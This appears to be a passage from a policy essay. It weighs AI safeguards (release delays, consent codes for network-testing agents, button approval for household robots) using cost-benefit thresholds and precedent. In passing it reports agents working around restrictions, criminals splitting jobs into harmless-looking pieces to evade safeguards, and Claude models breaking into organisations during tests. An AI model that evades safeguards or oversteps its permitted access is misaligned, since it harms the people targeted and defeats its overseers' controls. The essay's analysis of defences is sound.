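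Amodei's reasoning centers on the risk that a company that slows down alone will lose its lead to less careful competitors. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply. Amodei also rejects a general pause, partly for fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One would expect a company worried about its competitors to wait less than 60 to 90 days, though a critic could fairly reply that Anthropic is asking for more than it is prepared to do itself.

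David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that these costs would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 25 per cent at one earning $20 million.

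An exemption for small models would remove much of this burden, but it would also cover models that have been misused. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise. The offenders on the dark web forum that the IWF studied used models of this kind. A lawmaker concerned about abuse imagery should therefore base duties on what a system can do, such as undressing a person in a photograph, and keep compliance affordable for a small developer. A lawmaker concerned about AI systems designing more powerful successors has much better reason to consider a model's size.

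In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, and Sacks expected this to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. This is a sensible objection to a fixed threshold, since computing power gets cheaper and more companies will exceed it each year. Lawmakers could address the problem by raising the threshold regularly. Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, but liability is a weak deterrent when the harm would be too large for any company to pay for.

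Amodei has also faced criticism from people who want regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf and Sacks both give good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but those reasons are not evidence about whether a 60-day wait would reduce harm.

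Precedent can't tell us whether to delay release until safeguards are ready. Media generators did not design their successors, so their record contains no example of the harm that the delay is supposed to prevent. The agents that worked around restrictions are a closer precedent, but the harm they did was mostly minor. The case for waiting therefore has to rest on an account of how developers could lose control and how bad that would be. Suppose losing control would cause a loss of 1,000, and waiting would cause a loss of 30 but prevent 30 per cent of the larger loss. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of losing control is above 10 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent should support waiting, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent should oppose it. The number of past deepfakes should not change either estimate much.

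### How much evidence each safeguard needs

The same precedent can justify one safeguard but not another, depending on their costs. The table keeps the earlier example of a loss of 100 and a safeguard that prevents 30 per cent of it, and varies only the safeguard's cost.

| Safeguard | Illustrative cost | Threshold for *p* | What the precedent should establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check | 1 | 0.03 | People have done this type of harm with similar tools |
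| Limit on one feature, such as depicting real people | 6 | 0.2 | The harm is also common, and misusers need that feature |
| Long delay or ban | 30 | 1.0 | The harm will be large, and misusers have few alternatives |

A delay or ban can be worthwhile only if the loss is larger than 100 or the safeguard prevents more than 30 per cent of it. Justifying one therefore takes evidence of the harm's size and the safeguard's effect, as well as the type of harm. The record is strong evidence of the types of harm to expect but weak evidence of their size, as the jump in abuse videos in 2025 illustrates, so it supports cheap, narrow safeguards much more often than long delays.

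A narrow safeguard can still fail if it depends on a detail of how people will misuse the system, as OpenAI's limit on the length of GPT-3's output did. A consent check is safer in this respect because it depends only on the offender lacking the victim's permission, which is true of anyone who imitates or digitally undresses somebody against their will, whatever the motive.

### A permission check for agents

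Consent checks could also work for agents that test computer networks for weaknesses. The AI company hosting the agent could require the network owner's permission. The owner would place a code from the company on the network, and the agent's software would look for the code before scanning or attacking. Website owners already prove they control a site in much the same way when they apply for a security certificate.

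The precedent is more than strong enough to predict the type of harm. Criminals have already used agents for extortion, so *p* is close to 1 and the threshold formula reduces to *e* > *C*/*L*. If the check costs 6 and the loss is 100, the check has to prevent more than 6 per cent of the loss.

Precedent might not justify a safeguard that attackers can avoid. They can split a job into harmless-looking pieces, as the Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT probably did, so that nothing triggers the safeguard. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers. Suppose the safeguard recognises 40 per cent of attacks. If three-quarters of the blocked attackers succeed with another tool, it prevents 10 per cent of the loss and is worth having. If nine-tenths succeed, it prevents 4 per cent and is not worth having. Investigators at AI companies could narrow this range by recording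 how many of the groups they ban resume the same campaign elsewhere.

The check also has a benefit that doesn't depend on attackers. The organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests would have had no code on their networks, so the software would not have run the attack. For this to work, the check must be part of the tool that carries out the commands, because a rule in the model's instructions would depend on the model's own judgement of where it was.

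Most of the burden would fall on defenders. A security team responding to a break-in may have no time to install codes, and some old equipment can't store them. The AI company could exempt such teams after verifying their identity. It could also introduce the check for new accounts first, and drop it if legitimate users struggled and known attackers continued as before. A six-month delay to every new agent would be much harder to justify with the same evidence, because it would burden everyone who uses agents for ordinary work while attackers kept using the agents they already had.

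### A button on household robots

Given the Ecovacs and DJI vacuum cases, the best-supported forecast for household robots is that hackers will use the robots' cameras and speakers to spy on and harass people. A manufacturer could require someone to press a button on the robot before a new phone or computer could view its camera feed or steer it. The robot would have to enforce this rule itself and encrypt its video so that only approved devices could decrypt it, because the fault in DJI's case was on the company's servers.

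Requiring someone in the home to press a button once to approve a remote user is a small burden, which falls mainly on relatives who want to help an elderly person from a distance. The requirement should greatly reduce remote spying, because an attacker in another country can't press the button. Some hackers would turn to other household cameras, but those can't follow people from room to room. The two vacuum cases are enough to justify such a small burden, even though they don't show how common the harm will become.

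The button would do nothing about the incident in Cologne if, as seems likely, the suspects had the robot with them. A ban on humanoids in public places would address it, and would be much harder to evade than a software filter because the police can see a robot in the street. If a ban prevented 90 per cent of a loss of 100 and cost 30, the threshold would be about 0.33. But nobody knows whether the loss would be anywhere near 100, and the five known humanoid incidents can't support an estimate.

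Precedent supports inexpensive precautions, such as a barrier between a performing robot and its audience, which works whether the risk comes from a hacker, a software fault or a child who wanders too close.
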